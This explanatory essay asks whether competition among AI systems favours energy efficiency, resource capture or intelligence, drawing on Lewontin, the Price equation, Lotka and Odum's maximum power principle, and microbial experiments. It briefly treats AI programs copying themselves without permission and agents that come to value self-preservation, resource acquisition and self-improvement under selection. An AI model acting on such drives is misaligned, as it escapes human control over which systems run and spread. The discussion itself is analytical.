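# Selection pressure on AI systems: does competition favour energy efficiency, resource capture or intelligence?

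## What does it mean for AI systems to be under selection?

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants leave more copies or last longer than others. Charles Darwin described the process in plants and animals, but it doesn't depend on DNA, and people have long applied the idea to machines. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich trace this back to 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule over the world and its inhabitants.

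Artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for limited computing power ("compute"), electricity, money and users. If some systems get more of these and multiply faster as a result, the trait that spreads could be energy efficiency, resource capture or intelligence. Energy efficiency is useful output per unit of energy spent. Resource capture is the rate at which a system draws in energy, compute, money or other inputs, however well it uses them. Intelligence is the ability to find effective actions across many problems, including new ones. The most intelligent systems may not win, because intelligence takes resources to run, and a system that is more efficient or captures more resources could conceivably displace a smarter one. Even for organisms, biologists have disagreed about what competition for energy favours, at least since Alfred Lotka proposed that the winner is whatever puts useful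 energy through itself fastest.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in copying), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

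AI models supply examples of each. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. The models vary in task, language and licence, among other things. Inheritance comes mostly through fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a finished model and trains it further on a narrower set of examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formalises this as training a child model that starts with its parent's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine how a network behaves. The child keeps whatever the extra training doesn't change. The 2025 study found that related models resemble one another, but it measured this in the descriptive text that accompanies each model, not in the weights.

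The descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model differed in how much they were copied. The model had 18 direct descendants on the site, some fine-tuned and the rest compressed, but only two of them had descendants of their own. The whole family came to 147 models. We can't tell from the family tree alone whether those two succeeded because of a trait they could pass on or because of luck, and only the former would meet Lewontin's conditions.

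Scarcity is not on the list. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though neither has taken anything from the other. AI systems can likewise be under selection without a shortage of compute. A shortage can still change which traits help. While broth is plentiful, only the speed of division matters, but as it runs out, how much a cell grows from each drop may matter too.

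Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that there is cause for alarm because AI populations will meet all three conditions. Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are a bare minimum and that populations meet them to very different degrees.

### Fitness

Fitness is the rate at which a variant multiplies or persists, relative to its rivals. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* gives the simplest measure, the average number of descendants divided by the number of individuals at the start. If 100 copies of one model become 250 after a month, its fitness over that month is 2.5. A rival that goes from 100 to 200 has a fitness of 2, so the first model is 1.25 times as fit.

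That sum includes no term for intelligence, strength or usefulness. One of Lewontin's examples illustrates this. The bread mould *Neurospora* has a mutant called "poky", whose mitochondria (the bodies that supply a cell with energy) are abnormal. These mitochondria are fitter inside the cell even though they are worse for the mould. When they share a cell with normal mitochondria, they take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones.

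Software, too, can spread for reasons other than capability. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a network's fitness depends on both how accurately it classifies test examples and how many of its offspring work, so an accurate network whose copies often break can lose to a less accurate one that copies reliably. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a filter that detects explicit images, not a general-purpose system. Hendrycks notes that an AI product may also gain users by merely appearing useful.

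If "fit" means "leaves more copies", then "the fittest leave more copies" is true by definition and explains nothing. To avoid this problem, most philosophers of biology prefer to treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. An organism can be fit and have no offspring because lightning strikes it, just as a fragile glass may never break. On this view, fitness is a tendency that explains how many copies a variant leaves without being identical to that number, and the fitter variant leaves more copies often but not always.

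Even then, a simple average can mislead. Suppose one variant leaves two offspring every year, and another averages two by leaving one in odd years and three in even years. After ten years the steady variant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the erratic one has 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia, which takes the example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, gives 512 for the steady variant, but that is nine doublings.) Growth multiplies, so the bad years reduce the total by more than the good years increase it. In the same way, a model with steady demand could outgrow one that alternates between booms and neglect, even if both have the same average growth factor.

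### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolution, found a way to write any such change as a sum of two parts. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, it reads:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

Here z is any numerical trait, such as the energy a model uses per answer, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one round of copying to the next. w is relative fitness, scaled so that the population's average is 1. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its copies.

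Cov(w, z), the selection term, is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E(w Δz), the transmission term, is the average amount by which copies differ from their parents, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves. A population's average trait value changes because some variants leave more copies than others and because copies differ from their parents.

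To derive the equation, let variant *i* make up a fraction qᵢ of the population. After one round, its descendants make up qᵢwᵢ and have the trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so the new average is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average, the sum of qᵢzᵢ, leaves two terms. The first is the average of wz minus the average of z, which is the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The second, the sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ, is the transmission term.

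A modest advantage can add up quickly. For example, two variants of a model, A and B, start with half the population each, and in every round A gains 10% more copies than B. All copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. Following a device in *The Price equation program* (2018), each A has a z of 1 and each B a z of 0, so the average of z is A's share of the population. In the first round the covariance is 0.024, and A's share rises from 50% to 52.4%. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so A holds about 76% of the population after 12 rounds. After 24 rounds the ratio is 1.1²⁴, or about 9.85 to 1, and A holds about 91%. The next 24 rounds add only eight points, to 99%, because selection has less variation to act on as B becomes rare.

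If the whole population grows fast enough, there are more Bs at the end than at the beginning. The arithmetic is the same whether the 10% comes from A being cleverer, cheaper or better advertised.

Copying may also be imperfect. If 5% of A's copies turn into B in every round, perhaps because users retrain them, the selection term in the first round is still plus 2.4 percentage points, but the transmission term is minus 2.6. A's share falls and eventually settles at 45%. A would vanish, despite out-copying B in every round, if more than one in eleven of its copies turned into B.

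Biologists can often ignore the transmission term because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations are undirected. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how ignoring it elsewhere can mislead. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five of the previous generation. In the first run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In the third, they preferred teachers with the most complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. Complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three runs, yet the selection term was negative in the first, about zero in the second and positive in the third.

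AI is closer to Nettle's singers than to DNA. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect what they call evolvable AI to pass on acquired traits and to improve by design rather than by waiting for a lucky mutation, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The Hugging Face data already fit this description. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent share more traits with each other, on average, than with their parent, which suggests that developers keep changing copies in the same direction. For example, models tend to change from multilingual to English-only. They suggest that a strong market for English-language products is the cause, and that may be right, but a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. It would be evidence of selection if English-only models went on to have more descendants.

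The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it doesn't predict anything. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison, but replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. To apply the equation to AI, we would have to measure whether efficiency, resource capture or intelligence goes together with being copied in a given population at a given time.

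### What multiplies, and who selects

Before anyone can take that measurement they have to decide what they are counting. At least four things in the AI world multiply, or grow at the expense of rivals, and a trait that helps one may do nothing for another. (An agent, in the table, is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, usually under written instructions.)

| What multiplies | What counts as a copy | Likely selector | A trait that might help |
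|---|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | The same file on another machine | Developers and users who download it | Runs on cheap hardware |
| A model family | A new model built from an old one | Developers who choose a base to build on | Easy to adapt |
| An agent's instructions | The same text in another agent | Programmers, or other agents | Short, and works with many models |
| A company | Growth, or imitation by rivals | Customers and investors | Income above costs |

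*Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) describes the distinction philosophers of biology draw between replicators and interactors. A replicator passes on its structure when it is copied. An interactor interacts as a whole with its environment, and its success or failure determines which replicators spread. Genes are replicators, and a deer is an interactor. For a chatbot, the weights are a replicator and the running product is the interactor, including its price, speed and conversational style. Customers judge the product, and their choices determine whether the weights spread.

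Richard Dawkins also distinguished replicators that can have an endless line of descendants, like the DNA in a hen's egg, from dead-end replicators, like the DNA in her wing. Copies of a model that answer queries on a server until someone deletes them are closer to the DNA in the wing, while a copy that a developer trains into a successor is like the DNA in the egg. This may be why the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, an explicit-image filter, is different from the model with the most derivatives, FLUX.1-dev.

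Selection can also act in opposite directions on different units. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* that spreads inside cells at the expense of the normal type, while moulds that carry only the mutant die. Similarly, if a company sold its best model below cost, the model would spread but the company would go bankrupt. Units can merge, too. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports a speculative argument by Paul Rainey and Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they fused into the first complex cells.

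The selector is whoever or whatever decides which variants multiply. A developer may keep the candidate with the best test scores, and a buyer may keep the one that does the job for the least money. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines an AI program's fitness as the compute that humans allocate to its descendants, so humans are the selector by definition. If programs copied themselves without permission, the environment would be the selector, and selection would favour traits that get a program onto a machine and keep it running there.

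Selection on AI systems can be human-controlled or uncontrolled, though writers use different names for the two. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls the first the "breeder" scenario and the second the "ecosystem" scenario. Boudry and Friederich write of domestication and of AI "going feral".

### Efficiency, capture and intelligence

A system can have one of the three candidate traits without the others, though they are easy to confuse because successful animals and products often have some of each. A solar-powered pocket calculator, for example, is energy-efficient because it does sums correctly using very little light, but it captures almost no resources and can only do arithmetic.

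A fork bomb is a program of a line or two that only starts more copies of itself, until the computer has no memory or processor time left for anything else. It captures resources, but its efficiency is zero because it produces nothing useful, and it shows no intelligence because it never solves a problem. Tumour cells similarly multiply and crowd out the healthy tissue around them.

An AI system could be intelligent without being energy-efficient or controlling many resources. For example, a research model might solve kinds of problems it has never encountered, but use a hundred times as much electricity per answer as an ordinary chatbot and run only on the small, fixed share of one data centre that its developer allows it. Its fitness would be zero unless somebody decided to copy it.

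If energy is the only resource counted, a system's useful output per second is its efficiency (output per joule) multiplied by its resource capture (joules drawn per second). A system that is half as efficient as its rival but draws three times the power therefore produces one and a half times as much. Intelligence may raise either factor, by finding a more efficient method or a new source of energy, but it uses some of the system's energy to do so.

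## Does selection reward capturing energy or using it efficiently?

A system's useful output is the energy it captures multiplied by how efficiently it uses that energy, so selection could act on either one. Which it favours depends largely on whether there is spare energy to capture and whether rivals draw on the same supply.

### Lotka's principle

In 1886 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that living things compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can still do work. Sunlight and food contain plenty of it. A lukewarm pond holds a lot of energy as heat, but its organisms can use almost none of it.

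Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, reasoned that the advantage must go to organisms that best capture available energy and use it for the survival of their own kind. At first, such a species only diverts energy that its rivals would have used. But if some energy is unused, a species that can capture it will spread, increasing the total flow of energy through living things.

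The flow can rise because there is more living matter, or because the same amount of matter turns over faster. Lotka illustrated faster turnover with American farming. The United States then grew about 137 trillion kilocalories of food a year, enough for 88 million adults. If farmers could make crops grow twice as fast and harvest two a year, the land would feed twice as many people without holding more crops at any one time.

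He concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the energy flux through the system, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". The system here is all of organic nature, not a single organism. A moss that colonises bare rock adds to the total flux even if it uses far less energy than nearby trees.

According to Lotka, the flux rises only while there is unused energy and matter. Selection can act only on variants that arise, and he thought it probable, but not certain, that variants able to raise the flux would eventually appear. He wrote that where the energy supply is limited, the organism that uses its energy most economically has the advantage. Where the supply can grow, economy still helps, but he expected that competing species would eventually be equally economical and that the one better at tapping new sources would win. He admitted that he hadn't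 established what "compatible with the constraints" meant, and he called the paper preliminary.

Lotka's companion paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle* (1922), explains why he regarded this as physics. The laws of thermodynamics rule out some events but leave many others possible, and he proposed that natural selection helps determine which of those happen.

### The maximum power principle

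Lotka said little about how fast or how efficiently a single organism should run. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton took up that question in *Time's Speed Regulator* (1955). Odum had been puzzled by the low efficiency of photosynthesis, according to *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023). He and Pinkerton answered that a more efficient process can be too slow. Odum later named their idea the maximum power principle: systems with the greatest rate of useful energy use prevail. Unlike Lotka's flux, this rate leaves out energy that a system merely turns into heat.

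A battery driving a motor shows why speed and efficiency conflict. Suppose the battery has a fixed voltage V and an internal resistance r, and the motor has resistance R. The current is I = V/(r + R). The efficiency η is the fraction of the energy that reaches the motor. Since the same current passes through both resistances, η = R/(r + R), and the rest of the energy heats the battery.

Because r/(r + R) equals 1 − η, we can write the current as (V/r)(1 − η). The battery therefore gives up energy at a rate of VI = (V²/r)(1 − η), and the useful power is η times this:

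**P = (V²/r) η(1 − η)**

Raising the efficiency gives the motor a larger share of the energy but reduces the flow. The product η(1 − η) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when η is 0.5. At 90% efficiency it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 36% of the maximum.

| Efficiency | Energy drawn, relative to the draw at peak power | Useful power, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200% | 0% |
| 10% | 180% | 36% |
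| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A short circuit draws energy from the battery fastest but does no useful work, so maximum power is different from maximum resource capture. An owner would not always want maximum power either. If the battery holds 1,000 joules, a motor running at 50% efficiency does 500 joules of work, while one running at 90% does 900 joules but takes five times as long to drain the battery.

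Odum and Pinkerton's starting example was Atwood's machine, a pulley with a basket on each side, in which a heavy basket falls and lifts a lighter one. A very light load rises quickly but gains little energy, while one almost as heavy as the falling basket hardly moves. They put the best load at half the falling weight, which would again be 50% efficiency. Glazier (2024), in *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, cites a later calculation that gives 61.8%. The later figure is right if the baskets start from rest and we average the power over the whole trip. The power is then proportional to x√((1 − x)/(1 + x)), where x is the load divided by the falling weight, which is largest when x² + x = 1.

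Heat engines reach maximum power at a different efficiency. *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975) derives an efficiency of 1 − √(T₂/T₁) for an engine whose power depends on how fast heat can enter and leave it, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the heat source and the surroundings. For a source at 675 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, this comes to 33%, compared with a theoretical limit of 56%. These machines all deliver the most power at some intermediate efficiency, but the 50% figure applies only to the battery and systems that behave like it.

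These calculations don't include copying, so applying them to evolution requires assuming that the variant with the most power leaves the most descendants. *Linking power, efficiency, and bifurcations in consumer–resource systems* examines that assumption in a standard mathematical model of a consumer and its food. The consumer's power peaks at an intermediate efficiency. But when its traits evolve, selection brings it to that peak only if the trade-offs involved in changing those traits satisfy particular conditions; otherwise, it settles away from the peak.

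### Fitness measured in energy

Some biologists have gone further and defined fitness itself in terms of energy. Leigh Van Valen argued in *Energy and Evolution* (1976) that selection maximises the energy an organism controls and can use for growth and reproduction after maintaining itself. One attraction of this approach is that it gives different species a common measure. Counting offspring is a poor way to compare an oak, which may drop millions of acorns in its life, with an elephant, which may bear a few calves.

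James Brown, Pablo Marquet and Mark Taper (1993) defined fitness as reproductive power, the rate at which an organism turns energy into offspring. They modelled this as two successive steps, acquiring energy and converting it. If an animal could acquire energy at rate a and convert it at rate b, a unit of energy takes time 1/a + 1/b to pass through both steps, so reproductive power is ab/(a + b). Large animals acquire energy faster, but small ones convert it faster for their size. In their model, a mammal's reproductive power was highest at a body weight of about 100 grams, roughly that of a small rat.

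Elephants are hard to explain if selection favours this size in general. Reproductive power also leaves out how many of the offspring survive. The ecologist Jan Kozłowski replied to the paper in 1996 with *Energetic Definition of Fitness? Yes, but Not That One*.

Brown later reached a very different result with Charles Hall and Richard Sibly. In their 2018 paper on the "equal fitness paradigm", they estimate how much energy an organism passes to surviving offspring per gram of its body in each generation. They multiply the rate at which it produces new tissue by generation length, the energy content of the tissue and the fraction that ends up in surviving offspring.

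Small organisms produce more tissue per gram of body weight each day than large ones, but their generations are shorter, so production per gram over a generation is about the same. Generation time rises roughly with the fourth root of body weight, and daily production per gram falls by the same factor. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore takes about ten times as long to complete a generation and makes about a tenth as much tissue per gram each day. The energy content of dry tissue also varies little between organisms, at about 22.4 kilojoules per gram. Researchers have concluded from these patterns that microbes, plants and animals are about equally fit, and that no species has a built-in, lasting advantage.

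"About equal" is a loose description, because the surviving fraction in their data ranges from 10% to 50%. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because if a population neither grows nor shrinks over the long run, each gram of parent must leave about one gram of successor, whether the species is a bacterium or a whale. The comparison is also between species that have lasted, while selection in the Price equation acts on variants within a population. Two species can be equally fit on average while faster mutants are driving out slower ones within both.

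Glazier also disputes the conclusion. He treats the rate at which a species produces new tissue as its fitness, and how efficiently it acquires resources for production as a sign of local adaptation. He proposes that both decline as body size increases.

### Fast or economical growth

Microbiologists can directly test whether a mutant that consumes resources quickly will outcompete one that uses them efficiently, which can't be determined from the energy accounts of whole species. They often find a rate–yield trade-off, in which a process can turn resources into growth quickly or efficiently, but not both.

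*Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of ATP-Producing Pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) gives an explanation similar to the battery example. Cells break down sugar and store some of its energy in a molecule called ATP, which powers most of their activities. The energy they don't store drives the reaction forward. If a cell stored all of it, the reaction would stop, just as no current flows when the motor is 100% efficient. Respiration, which uses oxygen, yields roughly 30 molecules of ATP for each molecule of glucose. Fermentation yields only two, but a cell with plenty of sugar can make ATP faster by fermenting as well as respiring.

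Suppose type A takes in 10 units of food an hour and turns 20% of it into growth, while type B takes in 4 units and turns 40% into growth. A grows by 2 units an hour and B by 1.6, so A grows 25% faster even though B is twice as efficient.

Suppose organism A takes in 10 units of energy an hour and turns 20% of it into growth, while organism B takes in 4 units an hour and turns 40% into growth. With a stock of 1,000 units to itself, A would produce 200 units of growth and B would produce 400. If one A and one B share the stock, it lasts about 71 hours, and A produces about 143 units of growth while B produces about 114. A grows more because its faster intake outweighs its lower efficiency. Its lead is larger if the new growth also feeds and multiplies, as it does in real microbes.

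An individual can gain a lot from being greedy even though the population loses. With 100 Bs sharing the 1,000 units, each grows by 4 units. If one of them switches to A's way of feeding, it grows by about 4.9 units and the others grow slightly less. If they all switch, the food is gone in an hour and each grows by only 2 units. Selection doesn't prevent this, because fitness depends on growth relative to rivals, not on the population's total growth.

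Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj (2006) set up this kind of competition between two almost genetically identical strains of yeast. One strain both fermented and respired, so it grew fast but used sugar wastefully. The other relied on respiration and grew more per unit of sugar. In a well-mixed vessel with a constant supply of sugar, the wasteful strain displaced the efficient one. When sugar cycled between plenty and shortage, the two strains could coexist. MacLean and Gudelj traced this to intermediate products of metabolism, which affected how efficiently each strain could grow at different stages of the cycle.

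The trade-off between power and efficiency is common but not universal. Glazier found only a few clear cases of it in living systems, and many where power and efficiency rise together, including the growth of various bacteria, yeasts and protists. He thinks trade-offs mostly affect how organisms take in resources, and that power and efficiency tend to rise together when organisms use those resources.

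Part of the reason is that a system uses some energy just to keep running. An animal that needs 5 units of food a day just to stay alive and eats 10 has 5 left for growth, an efficiency of 50%. If it eats 20, it has 15 left, an efficiency of 75%. Glazier compares this to a car, which burns fuel while idling and becomes more efficient as it starts to move, until friction and air resistance reduce its efficiency at high speed. While a system's efficiency is still rising with speed, selection for speed will also make it more efficient.

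### When efficiency wins

Type A's advantage depends on the two types sharing a food supply. If we give A and B 500 units of food each in separate containers, A produces 100 units of growth and B produces 200. If we then repeatedly pool the growth and divide it among new containers, each with its own food, B's share of the population keeps rising.

Herwig Bachmann and colleagues did much the same with the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (2013). They grew the bacteria in water droplets in oil, so each founding cell's descendants had their own food supply. After repeated rounds of growth and mixing, strains with a higher yield evolved, whereas selection in ordinary well-mixed flasks favours fast growth.

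Partial separation can be enough to favour efficiency. In simulations by Pfeiffer and colleagues, economical cells could evolve when neighbours tended to be relatives, because much of the food a cell saved then went to its relatives. They suggested that this may have helped single-celled organisms evolve into multicellular ones, whose cells share a food supply but also share nearly all their genes.

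An AI model that has to run on a phone's battery is like the bacteria in a droplet, since any energy it wastes comes out of its own supply. Models in data centres that share an electricity grid are more like yeast in a flask, except that data centres pay for the electricity they use. The price makes the shared supply partly private, because the operator of a wasteful model bears at least some of the cost.

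Scarcity can also favour efficiency. So far A has always been able to find its 10 units an hour. If food becomes so scarce that each individual finds only 3, A grows by 0.6 and B by 1.2. B grows faster as long as each finds fewer than 8 units an hour, and A grows faster above that.

The ecologist David Tilman developed the R* rule to predict the winner of such a contest. R* is the level of a resource at which a species grows just fast enough to replace its losses. Above that level, the population grows and draws the resource down to R*. When several species compete for the same limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* should eventually exclude the others, because it can survive at a level too low to sustain them.

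Suppose A and B both lose 0.6 units an hour through death and upkeep. A breaks even when it finds 3 units of food an hour, and B when it finds 1.5. B's population therefore keeps growing until each individual can find only 1.5 units an hour. At that level, A makes 0.3 units an hour and loses 0.6, so it dies out.

This assumes that A and B are equally good at finding scarce food. If A could find more than twice as much as B, it would have the lower R* and win despite its waste. Scarcity favours whichever can survive at the lowest food level, and efficiency is only one way to do that.

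Tilman tested the rule on two freshwater algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. He grew each species alone and measured how far it could draw down the silicate in its water. Below 20°C *Asterionella* had the lower R*, and above 20°C *Synedra* did. These measurements correctly predicted which species would win when he grew them together. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, note that the rule has impressive support, nearly all of it from microbes.

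Fast and economical types can also succeed at different times. The plants that spread fastest take over newly bare ground. Once the ground is full, a plant can gain only at the expense of others. Roach, Salamon and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes at Multiple Scales*, conclude that living systems generally favour power early in their development and efficiency in the longer term. Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, makes a similar argument about forests. Trees put much of their energy into wood, which slows their early growth but lets them hold on to light and space for a long time.

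### Is the principle a tautology?

All this makes the maximum power principle hard to refute, because it fits every outcome unless someone specifies the constraints in advance. A supporter can say that a fast, wasteful species won because it had more power, or that a slow, thrifty one won because it had the most power that the constraints allowed.

Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Living things need energy, but physics alone doesn't imply that those that harvest more will leave more descendants. A plant short of phosphorus may gain nothing from extra sunlight, and a bird with food but no nesting site may raise no young.

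Gianinetti accepts that in its simplest form the principle is a truism. If several microbes grow on the same dish and differ in nothing else, the one that uses the food fastest will grow the most. Once the dish is full, the fastest grower can spread further only if it is also the best competitor, which he thinks is usually not the case. He therefore restates the principle to say that the dominant system is the one that uses energy fastest while also coping with its predators and outcompeting its rivals. This version is more realistic, but it is hard to identify such a system before it has won, and "outcompeting its rivals" is close to what the principle was supposed to explain.

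A fair test would measure each competitor's power separately, predict the winner and then let them compete, as Tilman did with R*. The principle would fail if the variant with less useful power won repeatedly under conditions the researchers had fixed beforehand. According to Hall and McWhirter, who are sympathetic to the principle, Odum never really tested it and sometimes said a direct test might be impossible. Others have since tried, including John DeLong in his 2008 paper *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments*.

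Hall and McWhirter also cite a survey of the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. At sea level, trees photosynthesise the most but also burn a lot of energy in the heat. High in the mountains they burn less, but clouds block the sun. The net energy gain was greatest at an intermediate elevation, as the researchers had predicted. Odum and Pinkerton's theory also leads one to expect such a peak, but the survey doesn't show whether selection moved any of the forests towards it, because it compared forests at different elevations, not variants competing at the same elevation.

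Models of competition don't always support the principle. According to Ju and DeAngelis, the R* rule predicts the winner better than maximum energy intake does in simple models. They then built a model of trees that divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood, and let trees with different strategies compete for light and nutrients. The winning strategy had neither the greatest energy intake nor the lowest R*. These trees were simulated, but the result shows that a precise version of either rule can be wrong.

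Some of the disagreement is about what Lotka meant. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, argues that Lotka was writing about the best use of available energy within constraints, and that later writers misread him. Sciubba mainly criticises "em-power", the flow of emergy, which Odum introduced in his later work. Emergy is all the energy of one kind that it took, directly or indirectly, to make something. A log's available energy is what we can get by burning it, while its emergy includes the sunlight that grew the tree. A theory about maximising em-power is therefore not Lotka's. Sciubba admires Lotka's reasoning but doubts that even the original principle applies generally, so he questions proposals to make it a fourth law of thermodynamics.

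Hall and McWhirter list many quantities that evolution might maximise, including power, energy flux, entropy production, efficiency, biomass, diversity and profit. *Thermoeconomics* proposes that the costs and benefits of each way of capturing and using energy explain more than any general law that evolution maximises one such quantity. The example of A and B fits this proposal, because its outcome depends on how much food each type finds, how well it uses the food and who else is eating, and no overall quantity has to reach a maximum.

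### Dissipation and effective accelerationism

In the 2010s, the physicist Jeremy England proposed a bolder argument based on heat instead of useful work. He argued that when an outside source of energy drives a collection of particles, some changes absorb a lot of energy and release it as heat, which makes them hard to undo. Over time, the particles may therefore drift into arrangements that were good at absorbing energy from that source. This process, which he named dissipative adaptation, could help explain how lifelike structures arise before there is anything for natural selection to act on.

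Popular accounts have sometimes overstated this as a claim that evolution favours whatever dissipates the most energy. England's earlier work sets a minimum on the heat that a self-replicating system must release, given how fast it grows and how long it lasts, but it doesn't show that selection favours releasing more. Artemy Kolchinsky's work on the thermodynamics of molecular replicators counts against that claim too. He derives a limit on how strongly selection can act, based on the free energy that a molecule dissipates each time it is copied. More dissipation allows larger differences in fitness but doesn't produce them, so a molecule can waste a great deal of energy and still copy itself slowly.

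Gianinetti's simpler objection is that if living things had evolved to dissipate energy as fast as possible, none of them would store it, and there would be no wood, fat or seeds. Hall and McWhirter likewise argue that selection acts on the useful energy an organism absorbs and that waste heat is incidental.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, bases a political argument on these ideas. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's members want AI to develop quickly with little regulation. They argue that thermodynamics is biased towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, because these are better at finding and using free energy, and that people should work with this tendency instead of resisting it.

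The first half of that argument is descriptive. Odum also extended the energy principle beyond biology, to national economies, and *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* extends it to artefacts and cultural evolution. But the evidence from organisms supports a much weaker claim. Capturing more energy tends to win when there is spare energy and rivals share the supply, while using energy efficiently can win when it is scarce or private. None of this shows that selection favours intelligence in particular, which has to capture or save enough energy to cover what it uses. Some effective accelerationists also expect conscious AI to outcompete unconscious AI, but the energy argument gives no reason to think so.

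The second half is about what is good, and it doesn't follow from the first. A virus that spreads faster than its rivals is fitter than they are, but we still vaccinate people against it. Defenders of the movement reply that they value the growth of life and civilisation, not everything that spreads, and that they oppose viruses because viruses threaten that growth. This position is coherent, but it depends on a value judgement that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

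The principle alone settles little about policy, because the conclusions Odum drew from it depended on the supply of fuel. In the 1960s, when fossil fuels were abundant, he thought the United States should keep competing to use them, because societies that chose to be more efficient would be overtaken. Near the end of his life, expecting those fuels to run short, he argued in *A Prosperous Way Down* that evolution would begin to favour more efficient societies, and he wanted less luxury consumption and less blind competition.

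## When does intelligence repay what it costs?

Intelligence takes energy to run, so more of it should spread only when it brings in more energy than it uses. In 2026, people on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing AI and rationality, argued about how often that happens.

### The argument on LessWrong

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a writer who goes by lumpenspace argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. On this view, a machine far cleverer than us might care only about making paperclips. Lumpenspace accepts that such a machine could exist but doubts that it would survive competition. It would have to master physics, economics and strategy while preserving its concept of a paperclip, however much its understanding of the world changed. It would also have to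 refuse any change to itself that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wanted only to become more capable would have neither burden. Lumpenspace therefore expects selection to favour agents whose goals lead them to improve their own intelligence.

The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that self-preservation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable start as means to other ends and become ends in themselves under selection. Intelligence, which lumpenspace calls "adaptation to adaptation itself", has a special place in this argument because, unlike a claw, it isn't specific to one niche.

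One commenter replied that all thinking uses energy that could do other work, so selection acts against thinking for longer, or modelling the world in more detail, than a task requires, and "something relatively dumb can outcompete something relatively smart". The commenter agreed that greater intelligence has sometimes opened up new supplies of energy, which gives evolution something of a trend towards intelligence, but argued that when the supply is fixed, the most competitive arrangement of matter often isn't the smartest. If no new supplies remained, the universe might end up full of "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread and feed.

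Another participant objected that the claim depends entirely on the word "unnecessary", since nobody thinks selection favours unnecessary intelligence, and that intelligence brings in energy as well as using it. Lumpenspace added that being intelligent means being able to think at length when a problem needs it, not doing so all the time.

That is a reasonable answer, but it raises a problem for the original essay. An agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would keep acquiring more even when the extra intelligence used more energy than it helped to gain. A rival that treated intelligence as a tool, and stopped before that point, would have more energy left for other uses. Selection could therefore favour intelligent agents without favouring agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

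### The break-even point

Suppose a small AI system gains 10E units of energy per round and uses 1 unit to run, while a large, more intelligent system gains 14E and uses 6. E is the richness of the environment, or how much there is for each system to find. The small system nets 10E − 1 and the large one nets 14E − 6.

| Richness (E) | Small system nets | Large system nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
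| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 |

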